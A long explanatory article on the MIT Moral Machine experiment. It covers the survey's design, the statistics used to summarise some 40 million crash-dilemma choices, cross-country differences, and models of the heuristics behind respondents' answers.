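# The Moral Machine: Crowdsourced Judgments on Driverless-Car Dilemmas and What Can Be Learned from Them

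## How the Moral Machine posed its dilemmas and measured the answers

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Researchers at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened it in June 2016, and within eighteen months people in 233 countries and territories had made about 40 million choices. *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), published in *Nature*, is the main analysis. The data set is one of the largest collections of moral judgments. Researchers have since tried to use it in policy proposals for autonomous vehicles (AVs, cars that drive without a human in control) and in software meant to make moral decisions. The conclusions the answers can support depend a good deal on how the team posed the question and how it reduced millions of answers to nine numbers.

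### From the trolley to the driverless car

The dilemmas come from the trolley problem, a puzzle in moral philosophy. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. Yet most of us would be appalled if a judge framed an innocent man and had him executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although this would also sacrifice one life to save five. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver must injure somebody, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would injure one person in order to help others.

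Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged Foot's explanation by retelling the story with a trolley whose brakes have failed and a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die. Thomson thought he may still turn the trolley onto the one person. Yet a surgeon may not cut up one healthy patient to supply organs for five. The difference between killing and letting die therefore can't fully explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

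Both philosophers kept the people on the tracks interchangeable, because they wanted to know whether the *manner* of a killing matters. Thomson mentioned that facts about the victims could change the verdict (the five might be gangsters who had tied the one to the track), but she set such cases aside. The Moral Machine instead varies the victims constantly and hardly changes how they are killed from one dilemma to the next.

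The immediate forerunner was a set of six online surveys about AVs. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put crash dilemmas to between 182 and 451 Americans per survey, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Average approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

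The researchers then asked participants to imagine riding with a family member and to rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protects its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice both passengers to save more people outside. The same participants still rated the sacrifice as moral on balance. In another survey, people divided 100 points among different programs for the car. The program that kills its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 when people were asked what they would buy.

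Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person has a reason not to. The usual remedy is a law, but participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. A rule that saves lives in rare dilemmas might therefore lead to more deaths overall, because it would discourage people from buying cars that prevent ordinary crashes. The researchers warned that these figures came from the start of a public debate and might not last. The figures also reflect stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case rather than what they do. *Science* published the paper in June 2016, and the Moral Machine opened the same day.

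### Why the team wanted the public's judgments

The surveys supplied the main reason for asking the public. Awad and colleagues argue that if ethicists agreed on a rule that citizens rejected, people would stay with ordinary cars and the ethicists' work would be useless. They thought officials who depart from public opinion need to know that they are doing so and will have to explain themselves, but they did not hold that policy should follow opinion.

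That argument justifies a survey, but it doesn't obviously require millions of participants. Earlier surveys had tested one preference at a time, such as saving many lives over few or the young over the old, or a combination of two or three. The team wanted to combine a dozen, which produces millions of possible scenarios, far more than an ordinary sample can cover. They also wanted to compare countries, which multiplies the number of participants needed.

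*Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza's account of the project, describes how the researchers modelled the survey on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. They had meant it as a companion to the *Science* paper. The survey crashed thirty minutes after it opened, and later went viral several times, through the front page of Reddit, Japanese Twitter and YouTube stars who filmed themselves playing. Critics soon objected that nobody should program cars this way. Awad and Dsouza reply that they wanted to start a conversation, not to recommend the data for training real vehicles or to replace moral philosophy.

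This method produced a self-selected sample. About 70% of the respondents were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. For the United States, the team reweighted the answers to match census figures on age, gender, income and education, and only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is only partly reassuring, because reweighting assumes that, for example, the older women who played resemble the older women who never heard of the site. The team also did not repeat the exercise for the other 129 countries in its comparison.

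### One session

A session consisted of thirteen dilemmas. In each, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed, and it can either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The visitor saw a picture of each outcome, with skull icons over those who would die, and answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

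That click was the visitor's only response, a forced choice between two outcomes with no way to call them equal or to decline. The scenarios assumed that the car recognised everyone correctly and that every death was certain.

The software filled each group with one to five characters from a set of twenty: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, boy, girl, elderly man, elderly woman, large man, large woman, male and female athlete, male and female executive, male and female doctor, homeless person, criminal, dog and cat. A button opened a written description for anyone who could not identify the icons. The software also randomized which picture appeared on the left and which on the right, and ran a short animation between dilemmas so that people could clear their minds.

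After the thirteenth dilemma, visitors saw which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share the summary or play again. From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and 492,921 of the respondents in the *Nature* analysis filled it in. Between November 2016 and March 2017 the team added nine languages to the original English.

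### Nine factors and 26 million scenarios

The team varied nine factors, six of which determined the characters on each side. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two for each of these six factors and one that was fully random, with any characters in any numbers on either side. Awad and colleagues explain how they varied each factor in a technical supplement.

| Factor | How the software built the two groups | Distinct scenarios |
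|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans against the same number of pets | 193,038 |
| Social status | Characters of higher perceived social value against the same number of lower value | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Fitness | Fitter characters against less fit ones of the same gender | 461 |
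| Number | A group against an identical group with extra characters | 1,168,629 |
| Total | | 1,421,927 |

The age row can be checked by hand. The six possible pairings are boy and man, girl and woman, man and elderly man, woman and elderly woman, boy and elderly man, and girl and elderly woman. Each dilemma has up to five pairs. Pairs can repeat, and their order doesn't matter. Counting "no pair" as a seventh option, there are 462 ways to fill the five places. One of these has no pairs at all, which leaves 461. "Young" is relative in these pairings, so a man counts as the older character when paired with a boy and the younger one when paired with an elderly man.

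The remaining three factors apply to every one of these scenarios. The software decided at random which of the two groups would die if the car stayed on course. It put the first group, the second group, or neither in the car; if neither, both groups were pedestrians. It also set the crossing to have no signals, signals that made it legal for a given group to cross, or signals that made it illegal. Each scenario therefore has 18 versions (2 × 3 × 3), so the 1,421,927 scenarios have 25,594,686 versions in total, the "26 million" that descriptions of the project often mention.

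That figure covers every scenario the software could have produced, and is a poor guide to what people saw. Number scenarios make up 82% of those possible scenarios but only two of every thirteen dilemmas shown, the same share as age scenarios.

### Which values had to compete

Because of these recipes, the six factors in the table mostly came up one at a time. In an age dilemma, both sides have the same number of people, and each boy faces a man or an elderly man, never a woman. This is good experimental practice, because a preference for the boy can't then be explained by gender or numbers. But it also means that in these dilemmas nobody had to choose between one child and three pensioners.

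The number dilemmas are milder still. The software made two identical groups and then added characters to one. Suppose one group is a woman and a boy, and the other is a woman, a boy and an elderly man. The smaller group has no type of character that the larger one lacks. The only reasons to spare it are that the larger group is in the car, is crossing illegally or can be saved only if the car swerves, or that the respondent dislikes the extra person, who may be a criminal. The extra character may also be a cat, so a choice between a woman and a woman with a cat counts as a test of more against fewer. Such cases probably make the preference for saving more lives look weaker than it would be with people alone.

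Direct conflicts between age and number appear only in the fully random dilemmas. These make up one in thirteen dilemmas and drew about three million answers, so the raw data do contain information about such trade-offs. Little of it goes into the nine headline figures, because Awad and colleagues used the random dilemmas chiefly to estimate how each single character fares compared with an ordinary adult. A programmer therefore can't work out from the headline figures how many old people respondents would give up for one child, however strong the preferences for the young and for the many.

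Conflicts with the other three factors, by contrast, are common. In every age dilemma, the software randomly varied circumstances such as whether the young group was jaywalking or would die unless the car swerved. Readers can therefore look up directly whether respondents still favour a child who crosses on red.

### From clicks to a measure of preference

The team analysed the choices with conjoint analysis, a survey method in which researchers vary many features of the options at once and estimate statistically how much each one affects the choice. Market researchers have used it since the early 1970s. The Moral Machine team used a version from political science. In a 2012 survey reported in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto asked Americans to choose between invented presidential candidates who differed at random in eight respects, including religion,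 income, age and military service.

Varying every feature at random separates the effects of features that usually occur together. Hainmueller and colleagues cite an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which other researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin all at once. Readers reacted differently to the two versions, but the experiment could not show which change caused the difference. The method also requires no theory of how people make decisions, so the estimate is valid whether a visitor to the Moral Machine weighed all nine factors or followed a single rule such as "never swerve".

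The result for each factor is one number, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It measures how much more often respondents spare characters with a given feature than characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Each dilemma becomes two records, one for each group, with a 1 if the respondent spared that group and a 0 if not. For each combination of the other features, the difference for age is the share of younger groups spared minus the share of older groups spared. The AMCE for age is a weighted average of these differences. With random assignment, an ordinary linear regression gives the same figure.

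For age the AMCE is 0.49. Every age dilemma has one younger and one older side, and respondents must spare exactly one of them, so the two shares add up to 1:

share for the younger side − share for the older side = 0.49

share for the younger side + share for the older side = 1

An AMCE of 0 means an even split, and an AMCE of 1 means that respondents spared the same side every time. For age, respondents spared the younger side in about 74.5% of contests and the older side in about 25.5%. The AMCE of 0.49 is the difference between those shares, not the percentage of people who favour the young. The AMCE of 0.06 for letting the car stay on course means a split of 53% to 47%.

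### Assumptions and checks

The AMCE has this meaning only if certain assumptions hold, which the team tested in the supplement. First, an answer must not depend on which dilemmas came before it. The team computed all nine AMCEs separately for each position in the sequence, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth, and found only small differences. Second, an answer must not depend on which picture was on the left, and this had little effect. Third, the software must have assigned the features at random, and the mix of scenarios in the data closely matched the intended one.

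Passengers cannot jaywalk, so simply comparing them with pedestrians would mix the effect of being a passenger with the effect of legality. The team therefore estimated the passenger effect only from dilemmas without crossing signals, and the effect of legality only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Scenarios without signals were more common than those with signals, so the team reweighted the answers to correct for this.

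The team also checked whether the way people used the site affected the results. People who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than people who relied on the icons, so the published effects may be somewhat too small. Results from phones and desktop computers differed slightly but pointed the same way. People who played again after seeing how they compared with others might have changed their answers on purpose, so the team also analyzed first complete sessions alone and found much the same results as in the full data.

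The standard error on the age figure is 0.0008, so sampling noise is negligible, and any serious doubt about the figure has to be about how to interpret it.

### What an AMCE can hide

The 74.5% is a share of contests, so it does not imply that 74.5% of *people* prefer to spare the young. An AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can even indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers.

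An AMCE can favour the young even when most respondents would spare the old if all else were equal. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 respondents always spare the young. The other 60 spare whichever group is crossing legally, or the old if the groups have the same legal status. Suppose also that legal status differs in half of the dilemmas, and that the young are crossing legally in half of those. The 60 then spare the young in a quarter of their dilemmas. Overall, the young are spared in 55% of dilemmas, which gives an AMCE of +0.10.

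The size of an AMCE affects how plausible it is that most respondents hold the opposite preference. For a population that mostly favours the old to produce an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, nearly half of the respondents would have to spare the young every time, and the rest would have to decide almost every case on other features, which is hard to believe. For small AMCEs, such as the one for staying on course, such a reversal is quite possible.

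The AMCE also depends on which groups the researchers pair in the dilemmas. Ganter (2023), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that in forced-choice studies it generally mixes people's preferences with effects of how the options were put together, and he proposes a different measure for describing preferences. The Moral Machine team points out a clear example of this problem in its own study. In the main data, young always faced old, women always faced men, and humans always faced pets. If half of the groups in the age dilemmas had instead faced a group of their own kind, the results would have been different. When young people face young people, one young group survives and one dies, whatever anybody prefers. The share for the young would fall from 74.5% to about 62%, the share for the old would rise from 25.5% to about 38%, and the AMCE would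 drop from 0.49 to about 0.245, even if no respondent changed their mind.

Awad and colleagues expect the same halving for gender, fitness, status and species. The figure for number would not change, and the figures for legality, swerving and passengers would rise, because respondents would have nothing else to decide by in the new dilemmas. The team left these dilemmas out of the main results to keep the figures comparable. Still, a ranking of the nine factors by their AMCEs depends partly on which pairings the researchers chose.

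## What forty million choices showed about age, status, species and country

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Awad and colleagues plot the nine worldwide AMCEs as bars and give exact figures for two, 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course. Their supplement plots the same nine measures for each of 130 countries. The table below lists the preferences in their worldwide order, gives the approximate spread of the country figures on those plots, and converts each AMCE into the share of contests that the favoured side won.

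| Preference, strongest first | AMCE across countries (approximate) | Contests won by the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 (worldwide 0.49) | 70% to 80% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
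| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Female over male | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 (worldwide 0.06) | 50% to 55% |

Even the strongest preference, for sparing humans over pets, had many exceptions. Respondents spared the pets in roughly 15% to 35% of the species dilemmas, depending on the country. Some of the humans they sacrificed were criminals or were crossing on red. Some respondents may have refused to let the car swerve for anyone, or clicked without much care. An AMCE does not separate these reasons.

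The preference for saving more lives grew with the number of extra characters, and the effect of two extra characters roughly matched the overall figure. The preferences based on legality and status are nearly equal in strength, and their order reverses in some of the team's checks. In a manuscript version of the paper, Awad and colleagues call the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. The preference for staying on course is philosophically interesting because it is close to the old question of killing and letting die. It may be weak because the car, like Foot's tram driver, kills somebody whatever it does.

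### Babies, criminals and executives

To rank single characters, Awad and colleagues used about a million answers to fully random dilemmas with a single character on one side. They compared how often respondents spared each character with how often respondents spared a lone ordinary man or woman. The baby in a stroller came first, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Doctors, athletes and executives came next, then the large woman and the large man. After them came the homeless person, the elderly man, the elderly woman, the dog, the criminal and finally the cat.

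Respondents spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult, and a lone cat 16 points less often. These gaps look small compared with the average marginal component effect for species, probably because the other side of a random dilemma could hold up to five characters. Respondents often sacrificed a lone adult to save a larger group, so the share of times they spared a lone cat could not fall much further. The ranking compares each character only with an ordinary adult, so it does not show how people chose between a dog and a criminal.

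The published status figure compares only homeless people with executives. The software's status dilemmas were broader, treating criminals and homeless people as low in social value, pregnant women, doctors and executives as high, and ordinary adults as in between. The team narrowed the analysis to measure status more cleanly, since criminals also raise the issue of guilt and pregnant women the issue of a second life. However, another passage in the supplement mentions removing only dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals, which would leave in some ordinary adults. The team reports a similar result with the removed dilemmas included.

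So the figure can't show how respondents would choose between a lawyer and a cleaner, or separate regard for executives from disregard for homeless people. The optional survey let people set the importance of status on a slider, but the *Nature* analysis left those answers out.

### Differences between respondents

From the 492,921 respondents who completed the survey, Awad and colleagues formed two contrasting groups for each of six traits: age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. For religion, for example, they compared the most religious quarter with the least religious quarter. All nine preferences held in all twelve groups. Men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

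The team also ran regressions with all six traits at once. It found effects "all below 0.1" and concluded that individual differences had no sizable impact. Men are 0.06% less inclined than women to spare female characters according to *Nature*, and 0.06 percentage points less inclined according to the accepted manuscript by Awad and colleagues. Neither unit is plausible, because even with the survey-takers' roughly one million answers to gender dilemmas, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 percentage points between men and women. A true effect of 0.06 points would be too small to detect, yet the team presents it as one of the most notable. The regression predicts whether the respondent spared the female side, a yes-or-no outcome, so a coefficient of 0.06 most naturally means six percentage points.

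If that is right, some of the differences are not small. A six-point change in one side's share of contests changes the AMCE by 0.12, because the other side loses what the first one gains, and the country AMCEs for gender range only from about 0 to 0.3. Respondents one standard deviation more religious would have spared humans over pets nine points more often. In the manuscript version by Awad and colleagues, more religious respondents were also less inclined to spare the lawful (0.08) and the fit (0.06), and more inclined to spare pedestrians (0.06). Effects of six points would bring the weakest preferences close to reversal among the most or least religious people, so this reading isn't certain either. Whatever the units are, no group reversed a preference on average, though many individuals within each group may have disagreed.

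### Western, Eastern and Southern countries

The team then looked for countries with similar moral profiles. It calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then rescaled them so that every preference had the same average and spread across countries. An algorithm started with each country in its own group and repeatedly combined the two groups whose merger added least to the variation within groups. This produced a tree of countries with three large branches.

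Awad and colleagues call these branches Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western group contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group combines Confucian countries and territories such as Japan and Taiwan with Islamic ones such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern group consists of Latin American countries, France, and some current and former French territories.

The preference for sparing the young and people of higher status was much weaker in Eastern countries and stronger in Southern ones. Southern countries also put less weight on sparing humans over pets and more on sparing women and the fit. Western countries were more inclined to let the car stay on course. The three groups hardly differed in how strongly they preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers or legal crossers over jaywalkers.

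These are differences of degree. Even in the countries with the weakest preference for youth, the younger side won around 70% of the contests. Some press coverage got this wrong, including Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, which reported that a cluster of Asian countries wanted to save older people rather than the young.

The geographical labels are also loose. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* noted that Czechs answered like Latin Americans and Sri Lankans like western Europeans. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries more finely, into nine groups, they placed Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar with the United States and Britain, and Brazil with Poland and Russia. They compared these groups with the nine cultural regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to surveys about values. About 59% of countries fell into a group whose most common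 cultural region was their own. That share is far higher than in the random groupings the team generated for comparison, but many countries still did not match.

Language does not seem to explain the pattern. The country groups barely changed when the team kept only answers from people who had relied on the pictures, although some countries with French ties switched groups. Spain is also grouped with its European neighbours rather than with Spanish-speaking Latin America.

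Two features of the method make individual countries' positions less certain. Rescaling gives all nine preferences equal influence, so an unusual figure for staying on course, where countries differ by less than a tenth, counts as much as one for species, where they differ by about four tenths. Some national samples are also very small, the smallest with only 101 people. If each of them answered the usual two age dilemmas, the AMCE for age would have a standard error of about 0.06. The margin of error would then be roughly 0.12 either way, enough to cover the whole spread between countries on age. Large samples don't have this problem (the largest had 448,125 people), but the algorithm gave every country the same weight.

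### National statistics that go with the answers

Several national statistics correlate with the preferences. The table gives the main correlations from Awad and colleagues as Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rankings of countries agree. It is 0 if the rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

| National statistic | Stronger preference for sparing | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
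| Individualism | More characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | The young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Legal crossers | 0.30 | 122 |
| Income per head | Legal crossers | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | People of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival | Women | 0.29 | 104 |

The individualism scores come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who based them largely on surveys of IBM employees. Awad and colleagues reason that individualistic cultures have a stronger preference for sparing more people because they stress the value of each person, while collectivistic cultures stress respect for elders. That may be right, but the two correlations are not independent evidence. Countries with a stronger preference for sparing more people also tend to have a stronger preference for sparing the young (a correlation of 0.65), so individualism may be correlated with a single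 underlying difference.

The supplement gives some reason to doubt that countries differ mainly because people in some of them clicked more carelessly. Carelessness would weaken every preference at once, so the preferences would rise and fall together across countries. But the preference for humans over pets has almost no correlation with the preference for the young (0.00) and little with the preference for more lives (0.11).

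Respondents in countries with a stronger rule of law favour legal crossers over jaywalkers modestly more. Awad and colleagues estimate an extra 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a World Bank index of the rule of law. They suggest that people who grow up with weak institutions see others break rules without punishment and become more tolerant of it. This result is compatible with the finding that respondents in the three groups of countries treated jaywalkers alike, because each group contains countries with both strong and weak institutions.

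The team offers several explanations for the correlation with inequality. People who meet inequality every day may absorb it into their moral judgments, or a culture with weak egalitarian norms may tolerate both unequal incomes and unequal treatment in the dilemmas. In the supplement, the team adds that wealthier people may have been over-represented among the respondents, especially in unequal countries. In that case, the correlation would partly reflect who had the time and internet connection to play. Checking this would require comparing people of similar income across countries.

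The correlation for gender uses an index that combines women's life expectancy relative to men's with the ratio of girls to boys at birth, which drops where parents abort or kill girls. Respondents favoured female characters more strongly in countries where women fare better on this index. Awad and colleagues conclude that people see men as more expendable where they devalue women's lives less. They report that their country-level results hold after controlling for several other national characteristics, but they do not claim to have found the causes.

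The team also measured how far each country's nine preferences lay from those of the United States. Countries that differ more from the United States in their answers to the World Values Survey also tended to differ more on the Moral Machine (ρ = 0.49, 72 countries). But in a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for only 18% of the variation in how far preferences differed from American ones.

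A companion study examined visitors' answers to three simpler, traditional trolley problems, which the website offered in a "Classic" mode alongside the car dilemmas. The switch case is Thomson's bystander case. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, so diverting the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In the footbridge case, the bystander must push someone off a bridge to stop the trolley.

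Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, found that people in all 42 countries accepted the sacrifice most often in the switch case, less often in the loop case and least often in the footbridge case. On average, about four in five accepted it in the switch case and about half in the footbridge case. The researchers think such a uniform order probably comes from basic features of human thinking rather than local norms.

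The level of acceptance, by contrast, varied a good deal between countries. People were more reluctant to sacrifice anyone in societies with low relational mobility, where it is hard to find new friends and partners and therefore risky to alienate existing ones. The researchers suggest that refusing to sacrifice a person signals that one is a trustworthy companion. In the car dilemmas, too, countries mostly agreed on the direction of a preference but differed on its strength. The trolley study is better in that it varied how the death comes about, which the car dilemmas hardly did, but its participants were also self-selected.

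### Whom the respondents represent

About 2.3 million people, mostly young, male and college-educated, produced the main data set. In *Reporting Summary*, a form that accompanies the *Nature* paper, Rahwan (2018) discloses that the team discarded 33,838 answers that took longer than thirty minutes. The team chose this limit arbitrarily after collecting the data, but it affected fewer than one answer in a thousand, and other limits gave much the same results.

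The most direct check on the sample is the reweighting of American answers. Awad and colleagues divided Americans into 300 combinations of age, gender, income and education. They had respondents in 280 of these, and the other 20 contain less than 4% of the people in the census data. The surplus of young men therefore probably did not produce the main American results, although reweighting can't correct for respondents' interest in driverless cars or liking for online quizzes.

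The worldwide figures weight each country by its traffic on the site. The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France contributed heavily, and the largest national sample makes up about a fifth of all respondents. Weighting countries equally would let Luxembourg count as much as India, while weighting by population would give India and China a very large say. The team considers each option justifiable but open to criticism. It kept the raw mix, arguing that the respondents resemble the technology enthusiasts who will probably adopt AVs first. This defence is limited, because an AV might also hit people who are not early adopters.

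Awad and colleagues also treat the correlations with national statistics as a sign that the data are reliable. The correlations make it unlikely that people clicked at random, but they support comparisons between countries better than they support the absolute value of any one figure. If the site attracted the same sort of young man everywhere, every figure could be too high or too low and the countries could still be ranked correctly. If it attracted a richer part of the population in some countries than in others, the comparisons would be less reliable too.

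In the manuscript version, Awad and colleagues note that they measured opinion before driverless cars had faced such dilemmas on the road. They think preferences may change once these cars kill identifiable people, and they offer their results as a baseline for measuring that change.

### Average choices and majority opinion

Even with a perfectly representative sample, the age figure could describe very different populations. Three quarters of people might spare the young every time while the remaining quarter always spare the old. Or everyone might spare the young in three quarters of the dilemmas and make an exception in the rest, for instance when the young are jaywalking. Both populations would produce an AMCE of about 0.49, although the first has a moral disagreement and people in the second mostly agree.

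Each full session contains two age dilemmas, so individual answers could help show whether people fall into two fixed camps or all have the same 74.5% chance of sparing the young in each dilemma. With two fixed camps, 74.5% of people would spare the young both times, 25.5% would spare the old both times, and nobody would spare each group once. If everyone had the same chance, about 55% would spare the young both times, 38% would spare each group once, and 7% would spare the old both times. Awad and colleagues do not report these counts, but they published the individual answers with anonymous identifiers, so others can calculate them.

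The AMCE alone does set a minimum for the share of people who hold a preference. People who slightly favour the other side but decide by other features spare each side about half the time, as long as those features vary evenly, so they add nothing to the AMCE. Supporters must then account for the whole figure, and even if they always follow their preference, their share of respondents must be at least as large as the AMCE. That minimum is about half for age but only 6% for staying on course. Country figures for legality and status are between about 0.2 and 0.5, so the AMCE does not show whether most people hold those preferences.

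Political scientists disagree about how much this matters. Abramson and colleagues object to reading a positive AMCE as a sign that most voters prefer a certain kind of candidate. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2023) defend the measure in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. The last three had introduced the AMCE.

The two sides mainly disagree about which question to ask. Bansak and colleagues argue that real candidates almost never differ in just one respect, so the strength of a preference matters as well as its direction. A voter who slightly prefers older candidates but cares deeply about taxes will often vote for a younger one. The AMCE reflects both strength and direction. It is the change in a candidate's expected vote share from having a given feature, averaged over the possible opponents. Bansak and colleagues liken it to a Borda count, in which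 each ballot gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. Abramson and colleagues worry that, like a Borda count, it can favor one option when a majority prefers another.

The defence is weaker for driverless cars than for elections. An election analyst can average over the kinds of opponents a candidate is likely to face, but the Moral Machine's random mix of athletes, criminals and cats does not match any known mix of crashes. A government deciding whether cars may take age into account would also want to know how many citizens accept such a rule when all else is equal. Answering this majority question requires data on individuals as well as the average.

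## The rules of thumb that explain the choices

The averages show how often respondents spared young or law-abiding people, but not how they chose. Few people could have weighed nine factors in each of thirteen dilemmas. They more likely relied on moral heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work but can fail in unusual cases. Researchers have tried to reconstruct these rules from the responses, and a readable formula with enough rules added predicts the choices about as well as a neural network does.

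### Heuristics and principles

The idea comes from research on judgments of fact. Most people guess that a few pages of a novel contain more words ending in "-ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter. This can't be true, because every "-ing" word has "n" in that position. People judge by how easily examples come to mind, which often works but fails here.

Moral rules can fail in a similar way. "Do not lie" is good advice, but not when a lie would save someone's life. In *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) argues that moral heuristics are widespread and cause errors, and that we can recognise these errors without first agreeing on a contentious moral theory. Moral errors are harder to identify than errors about the "-ing" words, which we can check by counting words on a page. Someone who follows a rule in a strange case may be making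 a mistake, or may simply believe in the rule.

*Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), one of the replies to Sunstein, addresses this difficulty by arguing that people deliberately maintain some moral rules, even rules that began as automatic feelings, and that we should treat these separately from mental shortcuts. Mikhail (2005), in *Moral heuristics or moral competence?*, objects that Sunstein explains people's mistakes without explaining their ability to judge well. He also defends the trolley problem, which Sunstein distrusts because rules that work in ordinary life may not work there. Mikhail replies that researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use unfamiliar cases, which can uncover the hidden structure of our intuitions. Both men could be right, since a strange dilemma may reveal a rule that people shouldn't rely on in that dilemma.

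Researchers can distinguish a heuristic from a considered principle by telling a person that the usual reason for the rule is missing and seeing whether they still want to follow it. The Moral Machine didn't include this test, so its data can show only whether people's choices follow the facts that would justify a rule. A pattern may also result from the options the site offered rather than from a bias or a principle.

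### The pull of doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. For example, some parents refuse a vaccine because it carries a small risk, even though the disease carries a larger one. Judging harmful acts more harshly usually makes sense, because people who harm others by acting tend to be more malicious, and surer of the result, than people who fail to help. But those reasons don't apply to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate, or to the Moral Machine, where the car has no malice and the deaths are certain under either option.

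Omission bias may matter more than the weak worldwide preference for staying on course suggests, because that average hides a lot of variation. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the most thorough study of the rules behind the answers, reports how people responded to particular dilemmas on the site. The table below uses its figures for crossings without signals, where nobody is jaywalking.

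| Choice | Favoured side spared when the car can stay on course | Favoured side spared when the car must swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Man over dog | 83% | 79% |
| Boy over elderly man | 93% | 83% |
| Woman over man | 81% | 51% |
| Male athlete over large man | 82% | 45% |

When saving the man required a swerve, the share of respondents who chose him over a dog fell by only four percentage points. The share who chose the athlete over a large man fell by 37 points under the same condition. Respondents seem to use inaction as a tie-breaker, which matters most when they have little other reason to choose.

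That could be a considered principle, since one can reasonably hold that a car should not redirect danger from one person to another with an equal claim to safety. It could also be a habit carried over from cases where acting really is worse. Or it could come from the design, which had no button for someone who thought the woman and the man should count equally, so leaving the car alone was the closest option. We can't tell from the clicks alone which explanation is right.

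### A formula for the choices

Agrawal and colleagues wanted a model of the choices that was both accurate and readable. They started with three simple models of 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians.

The utility model gives each of the twenty characters a number, its utility, and adds up the numbers on each side:

value of a side = sum of (utility of each character × how many of them are on that side)

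A standard formula called softmax turns the two values into a probability:

probability of sparing the left side = e^(value of left) ÷ (e^(value of left) + e^(value of right))

If the two values are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. The formula therefore allows for disagreement between people, which is greatest when the two values are close.

The rule-based model ignores who the characters are. It subtracts a penalty from a side if the car must swerve to save it, and another if the people on that side are crossing illegally. The hybrid model adds the utilities and the penalties, using 22 numbers that the researchers estimated from the answers.

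They called the utility model "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their consequences, and the rules "deontological", after the theory that judges acts by duties. The labels are loose, since a utilitarian who counts every life equally would not call a model utilitarian if it can value a doctor above a homeless person.

The researchers fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often each model predicted an individual answer correctly.

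| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.630 |
| Utilities only | 0.719 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts built into the dilemmas | 0.760 |
| Further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 0.764 |
| Two-way combinations with signals and swerving | 0.764 |
| Three-way combinations (final model) | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Ceiling | 0.804 |

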